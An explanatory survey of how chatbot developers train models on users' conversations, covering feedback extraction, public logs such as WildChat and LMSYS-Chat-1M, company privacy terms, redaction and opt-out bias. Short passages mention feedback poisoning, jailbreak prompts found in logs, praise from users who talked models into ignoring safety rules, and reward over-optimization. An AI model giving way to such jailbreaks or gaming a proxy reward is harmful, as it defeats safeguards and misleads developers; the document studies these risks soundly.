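# Training language models on their users' conversations: what the logs teach and how they mislead

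## What deployment logs contain and how they enter training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its answers with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once the model is released, people type requests, read the answers, complain about some of them and try again. The developer can keep a record of these conversations, called the deployment log. Training on users' conversations means using this log to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the hope that the next version gives better answers.

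Deployment logs are appealing as training data because the conversations already exist, and in many of them a user has explained what went wrong. How much a model can learn from them depends first on what the logs contain, which is less than one might expect.

### From one conversation to training records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short email telling her landlord that she is moving out. The model writes five paragraphs and gives one month's notice. She replies that this is too long and that her lease requires two months. The model then writes three sentences with the right notice period. She writes "Thanks, perfect" and closes the window.

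The log now holds five messages in order. It has no reference answer, which would be an email by a competent person that a developer could check either attempt against. It also has no comparison, because nobody chose between two emails written for the same request. The model wrote the short email after seeing the complaint, so the two emails respond to different inputs and don't form such a comparison. The log probably has no rating either. In 2022 Meta put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every message. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that users rated fewer than one bot message in twenty, and that only 19% of conversations contained any rating.

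What remains is a very plain kind of record. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write it as a triple (x, y, o). Here x is the conversation so far, up to and including the user's latest request, y is the model's answer, and o is the follow-up, the user's next message. Call the messages about the landlord o₀ (the request), y₁ (the long email), o₁ (the complaint), y₂ (the short email) and o₂ (the thanks). They yield two triples:

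- x = o₀, y = y₁, o = o₁, which pairs the long email with the complaint about it;
- x = (o₀, y₁, o₁), y = y₂, o = o₂, which pairs the short email with the thanks.

The histories overlap, since the x of the later triple contains the whole of the earlier one. A conversation yields one triple for each answer that gets a reply. If the user leaves after an answer, that answer yields no triple, whether she left because she was delighted or because she gave up. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. About 6,000 consisted of a single request and a single answer, so they yielded no triples. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000.

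A follow-up message may also contain no feedback on the previous answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. In another 27%, the user tried again and added some feedback or clarification, and in 1.25% the user expressed praise. The landlord conversation, which includes both a clear complaint and thanks, therefore contains clearer feedback than a typical conversation.

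### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose through the interface. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with an unusually thorough version of it. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, other). The bot then apologised and sometimes asked users to say in their own words what it could have done better.

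Such ratings are clearly positive or negative, but they are noisier than they look. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of a sample of the same messages again, and took the majority verdict. The crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the liked messages as good, compared with 82.5% of the messages that users had not rated. They also rated as good 53.2% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Either the users were careless or the crowdworkers missed something that the users could see, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

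Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from a user's follow-up message or behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of a user who asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user hasn't rated the response, but the question implies that the label was missing. They study implicit feedback partly because asking people for ratings can disrupt what they are doing. It also tends to be more informative. A thumbs-down on the long email would have recorded only that the user disliked it, while the complaint also identified what to change.

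Researchers do not all use the terms "explicit" and "implicit" feedback in the same way. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call a remark like "that's wrong" explicit because the user says it outright. Liu and colleagues call it implicit because the user was talking to the chatbot and had not set out to rate it. The second usage is more convenient for following what happens in training because it separates button ratings from written remarks. Such remarks are common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 usable conversations by hand and found feedback in 77 of them. Only 9 of the 101 instances were positive.

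### Paid annotators and real users

Developers have mostly shaped their chatbots with judgments from people they pay. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers from the model for a set of about 33,000. The result was OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

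Most of the requests in that project came from users, who typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where they regularly saw a notice that the company might train on their requests. Contractors judged the answers, though, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". When a model is trained on follow-ups, users supply judgments of the answers as well as the requests.

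The most obvious reason to train on users' conversations is money, since annotators must be paid while conversations accumulate through ordinary use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic extractor over a public log of a million conversations and collected nearly 174,000 pieces of feedback without paying anyone to judge an answer, though many of the pieces were wrong, as discussed below. Logs also show what people use chatbots for. Shuster and colleagues argued that crowdworkers follow researchers' instructions, so their conversations may not reflect what ordinary users want. Jin and colleagues tried to measure the difference by taking 500 requests from each of several datasets and computing the average distance between the texts in each sample. WildChat, a set of real conversations, scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for HH-RLHF, an older annotated set, and 0.848 for the newer HelpSteer2.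 On this measure, real conversations have only a slight advantage over good annotated data.

One reason to train on users' conversations is that users know things annotators don't, such as how much notice their lease requires. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. Another language model scored the revisions, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

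A user's private knowledge can also be wrong for other users, as two months is right for her lease but not for many others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, which is a reason to remember something about that user but not to give everyone vegan recipes. They had a model sort the feedback this way, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to every future user with the same question. In the complaint about the email, "too long" belongs in that group because she had asked for a short one.

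### Early systems and public logs

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a "self-feeding chatbot" for small talk that estimated from each incoming message how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was high, the partner's message became a new example for the bot to imitate. When it was low, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later learned to predict the reply. After retraining on 60,000 examples of each sort, a bot that had started with 20,000 ordinary training examples picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 39.7% of the time, up from 30.3%. One that had started with 131,000 improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%. The "users" were crowdworkers, and imitating them makes sense only in small talk, where both sides play the same role. A chatbot that imitated people asking for help would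 learn to make requests instead of fulfilling them.

BlenderBot 3 applied the idea in a public deployment open to adults in the United States, who could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the shared data. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain it in large batches rather than update it during conversations. They expected some users to be hostile and others not to care enough to give good feedback. The deployment collected over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of explicit feedback. Xu and colleagues used part of this data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for the original. That is a large gain, but it cannot be attributed to users alone because the training also used crowdworkers' judgments of the logged messages.

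Meta published the conversations, but they were chat for its own sake. Outside researchers could study assistants at scale only after WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M appeared. WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. Much of the later research trains small open models on one of these logs, so any conclusions about the large commercial systems are inferences.

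### How training uses the record

In training, a chatbot is a policy, written π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over possible answers y to a given conversation x. Training changes these probabilities. Given the request about the landlord, the policy puts some probability on the five-paragraph email, some on a three-sentence one, and very little on a poem.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct form of training. The developer supplies an answer, and the algorithm makes it more probable, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). In a log, the best candidate for that answer is often a revision that the user seemed to accept.

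Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the policy generates. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers train a separate reward model on human judgments to predict how much people would like an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that the resulting reward is "at best a proxy objective". If the people who made the judgments tended to prefer longer answers, length will raise the score, and a policy trained hard enough against that score will become long-winded, which Lambert calls over-optimization. Some methods, such as DPO and KTO, skip the separate reward model and learn directly from preferred and rejected answers or from good and bad labels.

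The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the reference model π_ref, and trains the policy to maximise, on average,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero when the two agree. Suppose the original model wrote long and short emails equally often, and training has shifted the balance to 90% short. The divergence is then 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The factor β sets the price of that shift. A high price means that little changes, and a low one leaves the policy free to exploit whatever is wrong with the reward.

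Training on logs is on-policy when the model being updated wrote the answers and off-policy when another model did. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" loosely. Strictly, the model must have produced the answer in exactly its present state, but answers from the same edition just before the update usually count. A company that retrains its chatbot on last month's log is at most on-policy in this looser sense, and outsiders rarely get even that close. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, so when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on them, the models were learning from reactions to text they might never have produced. An exact correction would require the probabilities that the original models gave to their own words, which the log doesn't include. Jin and colleagues replaced the old answers with new ones from Llama,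 the model family they were training. This brings the answers closer to what the trained model would write but creates another mismatch, since the users' follow-ups still respond to the old answers.

After the update, an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two, very often checks whether the model has improved. But a judge that has never seen the lease can't tell that two months is correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations where, by their own scoring, only the revision informed by the user's complaint had fixed the problem. Their judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases when the larger model had written both revisions, and in 54% when the smaller one had.

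### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

Put together, the route from conversation to new model has five steps, and each has a characteristic failure.

1. The developer collects conversations, and gets whoever happened to turn up. By a safety classifier's rough count, about 30% of the people who talked to BlenderBot 3 were abusive or were trying to trip it up. Some users may even give false feedback on purpose to corrupt a later model, which is feedback poisoning.

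2. Software, usually another language model, searches the follow-ups for feedback, and it makes mistakes in both directions. The extractor that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built in 2024 flagged 134 passages in conversations where a human reader had found 101. Only 58 of its finds were correct. It took "Can I make you on my own computer?" for a complaint about an unclear answer, when the user was probably just curious.

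3. The developer converts the feedback into a training signal, such as a label or a rewritten answer, and may mistake approval for quality. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some of the praise came from users who had talked the model into ignoring its safety rules and were cheering it on. They report that simply promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

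4. The algorithm updates the policy, which improves at what the signal rewards and can slip elsewhere. InstructGPT lost ground to its predecessor on public tests of reading comprehension and of translation from French, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing the original kind of training text back in.

5. The developer releases the new model, whose conversations fill the next log, and errors can start to feed on themselves. Hancock and colleagues tried adding the self-feeding chatbot's own answers to its training examples. Its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 39.0%, and to 40.4% when they kept only the answers that seemed to have satisfied the partner. That was a single round of retraining, and a chatbot in commercial use may go through many.

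## Whose conversations are collected, and on what terms

Users can change a chatbot through their follow-up messages only if they chose that chatbot, left the training setting on, continued after the first answer and reacted to it. Most people don't meet all of these conditions, and those who do are not typical users.

An invented example shows how quickly modest differences add up. Suppose a chatbot has 900 casual users, who each have 5 conversations a month, and 100 enthusiasts, who each have 20. Each row below includes only what is left from the row above.

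| Invented figures | Casual users | Enthusiasts | Enthusiasts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Conversations in a month | 4,500 | 2,000 | 31% |
| Training left on (80% in both groups) | 3,600 | 1,600 | 31% |
| User writes a second message (30% and 75%) | 1,080 | 1,200 | 53% |
| The conversation contains feedback (10% and 50%) | 108 | 600 | 85% |

Suppose that nine users in ten are casual users who find the answers too long, and the rest are enthusiasts who find them too short. Enthusiasts talk four times as much as casual users, write a second message two and a half times as often, and then give feedback five times as often, so each enthusiast has fifty times the influence of a casual user. As a result, 85% of the feedback comes from people who want longer answers.

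Real logs narrow in the same way. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the collection of that name, reports that about 41% of its conversations go beyond a single exchange. Liu and colleagues labelled the later user messages in 34 WildChat conversations by hand. They found feedback in 165 of those messages, 85 of which were the user's fifth or later. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who have longer conversations supply much of the feedback.

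A small group of users is also overrepresented in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues searched the log for prompts that people copy from the internet to get around a chatbot's content rules. They found one of these prompts 3,903 times, from only 211 users, or about one in a thousand of the people in the log.

### WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareLM

To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put a GPT-3.5 Turbo chatbot and a GPT-4 chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their consent before typing anything. This arrangement selects for people who want free access to GPT and don't mind strangers reading what they write. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of the opening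 requests were for creative writing or help with writing, and 7% for coding. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing large chat logs, reports a cluster of people writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers also suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, which affected what the log contains.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected a million conversations from a model-testing site where visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models of their choice. Zheng and colleagues drew users in with a public ranking of the models. The default model was Vicuna, a small open model, and its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. They sorted the requests from a sample of English conversations into twenty topic clusters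 and found that most concerned coding and software. Two of the clusters contain many near-identical requests, which they suspect came from scripts that submitted them in batches, so there may have been no person reading the answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two logs, and most of the figures below are theirs.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
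| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Internet (IP) addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, about half Vicuna-13B |
| Languages | 68 | 65 |
| Messages in English | 53% | 78% |
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| User messages that OpenAI's safety filter flagged | 6.1% | 3.1% |

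Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Zheng and colleagues, using different software, counted 154 languages in their own log. Counting addresses is a poor way to count people, since several people can share one address and one person can use several. The last figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of only 1,000.

Liu and colleagues rated the quality of the requests with an existing scoring guide for prompts, and WildChat scored higher. They describe its requests as longer, with more complex instructions, and those in LMSYS-Chat-1M as shorter, with more edge cases and badly defined tasks. This fits people's reasons for using each service. Someone who needs a cover letter has to explain what job it is for, while someone testing whether a model can be fooled can type a riddle. The tester may then reply by judging the model's cleverness, and that feedback is of little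 use for helping someone write a cover letter. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise treats the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit requests tend to come early.

WildChat is closer to everyday use, but OpenAI's filter flagged its users' messages about twice as often as those in the other log. Most of the flagged messages were sexual. Praise in either log can come from people whose harmful requests succeeded, a problem discussed later.

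Even so, the requests are good enough to train on. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on part of WildChat and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten. It averaged 6.35, compared with 6.26 for Meta's chat version of the same model and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. But their model learned by imitating GPT's answers, so the result is weak evidence of how useful users' reactions are.

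Researchers add their own filters before they analyse these logs. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removes immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and samples 100,000 of the rest. These filters make sense for studying ordinary use, but they also exclude people a commercial developer would have to deal with. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations to build a benchmark, which matters when judging models trained on the rest.

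A larger edition, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses late in that period. Its analysis stops at September 2024 to avoid most of this traffic, which did not look like conversation. Outsiders who rely on public data therefore have to choose between older conversations and recent ones that may not be genuine.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records volunteers' chats on several sites. Volunteers can rate their chats, and the extension waits 24 hours before uploading them so that volunteers can delete anything private. The full ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Most come from existing datasets, including WildChat and conversations from the LMSYS site. Combining datasets adds models and languages,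 but the collection still overrepresents people who wanted free access to GPT and people who were testing chatbots. The extension adds another bias because it contributes only chats that volunteers were willing to publish.

### What companies collect by default

These public logs are tiny compared with the logs companies hold. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, almost all of whom agreed to its terms without reading a research consent form.

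*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such terms. It covers the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team followed links from each company's main privacy policy, as of May 2025, to narrower policies and help pages, and opened new accounts to see what a user would see. This produced 28 documents. They classified the passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second member checked each person's work. They did not use language models for this because they did not trust the models' accuracy.

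King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is clear for five, but Amazon's written policies did not mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. The companies typically excluded business customers' data from training. Four appeared to include children's chats, though for some of them the researchers inferred this from the lack of a stated exception. Only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

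The study also shows how hard these documents are to read. OpenAI's terms were spread over at least six of them. In their summary table, King and colleagues list Google as offering a way to opt out, but in their text they write that it offers no clear one. A policy that allows a company to train on chats also doesn't show how many it uses, which could be all of them or a thousandth.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). The setting, named "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business, education and healthcare workspaces or on API requests. Users can also open a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for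 up to 30 days. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in it.

Anthropic used to train on chats with its chatbot, Claude, only when users had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps the chats of users who allow training for five years and those of other users for 30 days. The change does not cover its business, government and education services or its API. Anthropic describes the new policy as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes in terms of service, calls it opt-out because Anthropic may train on the chats unless the user disables the setting.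 Wheeler's description is more useful for predicting whose chats end up in the data, since people tend to leave settings alone.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic may train on some conversations even when the user has turned the setting off. It may use chats that its safety systems have flagged to train models that detect misuse, and it may train on conversations that users have rated. It stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and says it removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Anthropic also says it doesn't train on incognito chats, even when the setting is on.

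Gemini users can control in their activity settings whether Google uses their chats to improve its AI models (Google, 2026). With the "Keep Activity" setting off, Google still uses chats to respond and to protect its users and the public, sometimes with human reviewers. King and colleagues found that Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and that users could change this to three or 36 months. Google kept chats that a reviewer had read for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original (Google, 2025).

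King and colleagues read the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon terms from May 2025, which may have changed since. Microsoft offered an opt-out and excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Meta offered no clear way to opt out.

### The people who read the chats

A company can train a model on users' conversations with feedback from contractors instead of from the users themselves. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen internal instructions, the rating system and some of the prompts. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. Part of the aim is to make the chatbot flatter people less.

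This is close to the InstructGPT arrangement, in which users supplied the requests and paid workers judged the answers. Contractors can reject an answer that a user would have enjoyed for the wrong reasons, but they have to guess what the user wanted. The policies cover both contractors' ratings and users' follow-ups, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what proportion of its training relies on each, or whether it uses follow-ups at all.

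Contractors' judgments are not fully reliable either. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that employers dismissed several contractors for letting AI do the work. Some projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox cites. Two contractors described the dismissals, and a third showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter. The evidence of sabotage is weaker. One anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but a single account doesn't show how common this is.

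Few users seem to expect a human reader. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep their contents secret. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who have the training setting on. Google is more open about human review. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reproduces a Gemini notice that people review some saved chats. Constantin also reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

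### What redaction leaves behind

Companies and researchers try to remove personal details before anyone reads or trains on a chat. Their software looks for details with a recognisable form, such as names, email addresses and card numbers. It might remove both names from a tenant's email to her landlord but leave in that she is moving on the 14th, has two cats and lives above her sister's bakery, so a neighbour would still know who wrote it.

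OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to clean chats for contractors. The company acknowledges, in a description Cox quotes, that the model can miss unusual identifiers and indirect references to private matters. Contractors also sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that people reviewing chats for Meta also saw personal details, including real names. King and colleagues cite other journalists who identified at least one person from such a chat.

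Public logs have the same weakness, and anyone can download them. Zhao and colleagues name ten languages in which their software removed personal details from WildChat, though the log contains 68. They also replaced each IP address with a code, but the same address always gets the same code, so a reader might connect one person's conversations. A first name in one and an employer in another could then be enough to identify that person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use similar software on chats from their extension, but still warn that nobody should assume a shared text is fully anonymous. They can remove a chat from later releases, but not from copies people have already downloaded.

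Training also creates a risk of memorisation, which means that a model can reproduce part of its training data when given a suitable prompt. If an SFT example is an email with the tenant's phone number, training makes the digits slightly more likely to follow the words that preceded them. One appearance may have little effect, but if she pastes the same signature into two hundred conversations, training raises the probability of those digits two hundred times. Leaving the user's own messages out of the training target does not solve this, because the chatbot's answer is an email that repeats her number. Training that rewards good answers has the same problem, because it makes the whole answer more likely, including the digits.

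Developers accept that models can retain personal data. King and colleagues quote a policy in which Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data that training may have captured by accident. This should make leaks rarer, but it changes the model's behaviour without removing any personal data from its parameters. A user who later opts out of training does not remove that data either. Anthropic stops using the user's stored chats in future training runs, but the chats remain part of models already trained and of training already under way.

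It is much harder to establish how often a commercial chatbot reveals something from another user's chat. An outsider who sees a plausible phone number in an answer cannot check it against the company's training data. She could type an invented number into many of her own chats and ask a later model for it, but if the model didn't produce the number, she wouldn't know whether it had trained on those chats at all or had trained on them without retaining the number.

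### What opt-outs do to the sample

Opting out protects people but also changes whose preferences the next model learns. In the invented example, both groups allowed training on 80% of their conversations. If the enthusiasts lowered that to 40%, their share of the feedback would fall from 85% to 74%. If only the casual users lowered theirs to 40%, the enthusiasts' share would rise to 92%. The overall opt-out rate matters less for bias than the difference between the groups' rates.

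There are reasons to expect such differences. A lawyer handling confidential papers has more reason to opt out than someone asking for a poem. Temporary and incognito chats probably remove many conversations about health, money and relationships, even from people who otherwise allow training. Excluding business accounts removes a lot of professional work, although work done on personal accounts remains. At OpenAI, a conversation rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down can be used for training even if the user has opted out, so the data may include the most cautious users only when they are pleased or annoyed enough to click.

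A developer can correct some of this by giving more weight to underrepresented people. In the invented example, counting each casual user's feedback fifty times would restore casual users to 90% of the total, but it would also multiply by fifty any mistake in reading those 108 conversations. Weighting also works only if the people who remain in the data resemble those who left. Lawyers who leave the training setting on may be the ones asking hypothetical questions, and giving their conversations more weight would not supply the missing questions about real clients.

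Nobody outside the companies knows how many people opt out, which people they are, or whether any company corrects for their absence. Researchers cannot find out from the public logs either, because everyone in those logs had to agree to share their conversations.

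## Finding feedback in a conversation

Before a developer can train on users' feedback, someone has to find it among everything else users type. People can do this by hand for a few hundred conversations, but for a million, researchers use a language model. They first have to decide what counts as feedback, and that decision affects the results a good deal.

### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues listed five kinds of feedback in 2024, adapting earlier work on how people respond to a chatbot's errors. They count part of a user's message as feedback only if it refers to the chatbot's last answer. The examples below are invented variations on the landlord conversation, and the counts come from the 223 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that the team could use.

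| Kind of feedback | Invented example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I want a short email telling my landlord I'm moving out." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification, or for something missing | "Could you add a subject line?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, my lease requires two months' notice." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's the wrong notice period." | 13 |
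| Praise | "Thanks, perfect" | 9 |

It makes sense to separate messages that correct an error from those that only point it out. If a user says the notice period in a drafted email should be "two months", a developer can use that to write a better email, whereas "That's the wrong notice period" only marks the draft as bad. Praise is usually easy to spot from its vocabulary. Rephrasing is much harder to spot because the message may contain no criticism, so a reader has to notice that the user already asked for the same thing.

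People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback either. One of the researchers labelled the whole sample, and a second person relabelled 68 of the conversations. Their agreement on whether feedback was present had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. When both saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time.

Other researchers classify follow-up messages differently. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), which analyses mostly Korean conversations with a search engine, classifies a repeated question as a clarification of what the user wants, separate from reactions to the answer. In *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose only two classes, negative for attempts to fix the answer and positive for messages that carry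 on from it. They take carrying on as a sign that the user got what she wanted. Under that scheme, a tenant who gave up on the email and asked for a list of removal firms might count as satisfied.

### How a language model extracts it

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, a prompt with definitions of the five kinds of feedback, a short example of each, and one complete conversation. The model had to copy every passage of feedback from the user's messages and name its kind, in a fixed format, or write "No Feedback" if there was none. For the landlord conversation, a perfect output would list only the complaint, as an error with a correction, and the thanks, as praise. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages and any kind of feedback that was not one of the five.

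The definitions were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the human labels. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before there was any answer to judge. The researchers also asked the model to rate its confidence in each passage from 1 to 5, hoping to discard the doubtful cases, but it gave over 96% of them a 5.

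A detector's precision is the share of the passages it flags that are feedback, and its recall is the share of all the feedback that it finds. With the full prompt, the model's 58 correct finds gave it a precision of 43% and a recall of 57%. It named the right kind of feedback for only 38 of them, but it never confused praise with criticism, so a developer who only needs to tell the two apart can ignore most of these errors.

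Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. The human annotators' guidelines described a request for clarification as asking for something the last answer should have included, such as a code solution. The model's prompt gave only the examples "Are you sure?" and "Is it really that...", which suggest that the user doubts the answer.

### How common feedback is

The 77 conversations with feedback are 35% of the 223 usable ones, or 26% of the original 300. The automatic extractor found feedback more often, in 454 of the first 1,000 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that went beyond a single exchange, and in 485 of the first 1,000 in WildChat. These figures are probably too high, since the extractor had returned a third more passages than the human reader in the hand-labelled sample.

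*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure, with feedback in about 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations. GPT-4o looked for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from rules that GPT-4 had worked out from conversations with thumbs ratings. The 12.8% is slightly too high because it adds the 5,447 conversations with signs of satisfaction to the 13,582 with signs of dissatisfaction, counting any conversation with both twice. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which Shi and colleagues describe as similar to human performance. The estimate for WildChat is therefore 49% or 13%, depending on the detector, the definition of feedback and the part of the log.

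Liu and colleagues tried to get a fuller picture by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half of the conversations, and their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which kind. They later dropped one conversation. The results depend on how far the conversation had gone:

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M (74 conversations) | WildChat (34 conversations) |
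|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so we can't tell from these percentages how common feedback is in the whole log. The messages in the table also add up to 327, while elsewhere Liu and colleagues give totals of 433 and 443. Feedback makes up 83% of the messages if the total is 327 and a little over 60% if it is either of the others.

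The WildChat conversations were a small random sample. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify WildChat's messages, it found feedback or praise in fewer than two in five of those after the opening request. The people labelling by hand were looking for feedback, so they may have been more likely to see it in an ordinary next request. Feedback is probably common in long conversations, but it is less safe to conclude that nearly every late message contains some.

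Praise is rare in all of these counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' extractor found about 15 negative cases for each positive one. Shi and colleagues found only 3.4 dissatisfied messages for each satisfied one, but they counted joking with the chatbot and following its advice as signs of satisfaction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that praise is rarer because users may get a better answer by correcting the chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

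### How many cases a detector misses

Liu and colleagues also wrote a new prompt, with four worked examples, for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With this prompt, the model had a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9% on their fully labelled conversations. At those rates, if a log contained 1,000 messages with feedback, the model would find 359 of them and miss 641. It would also flag about 229 messages that contain no feedback, almost two in five of all the messages it flagged.

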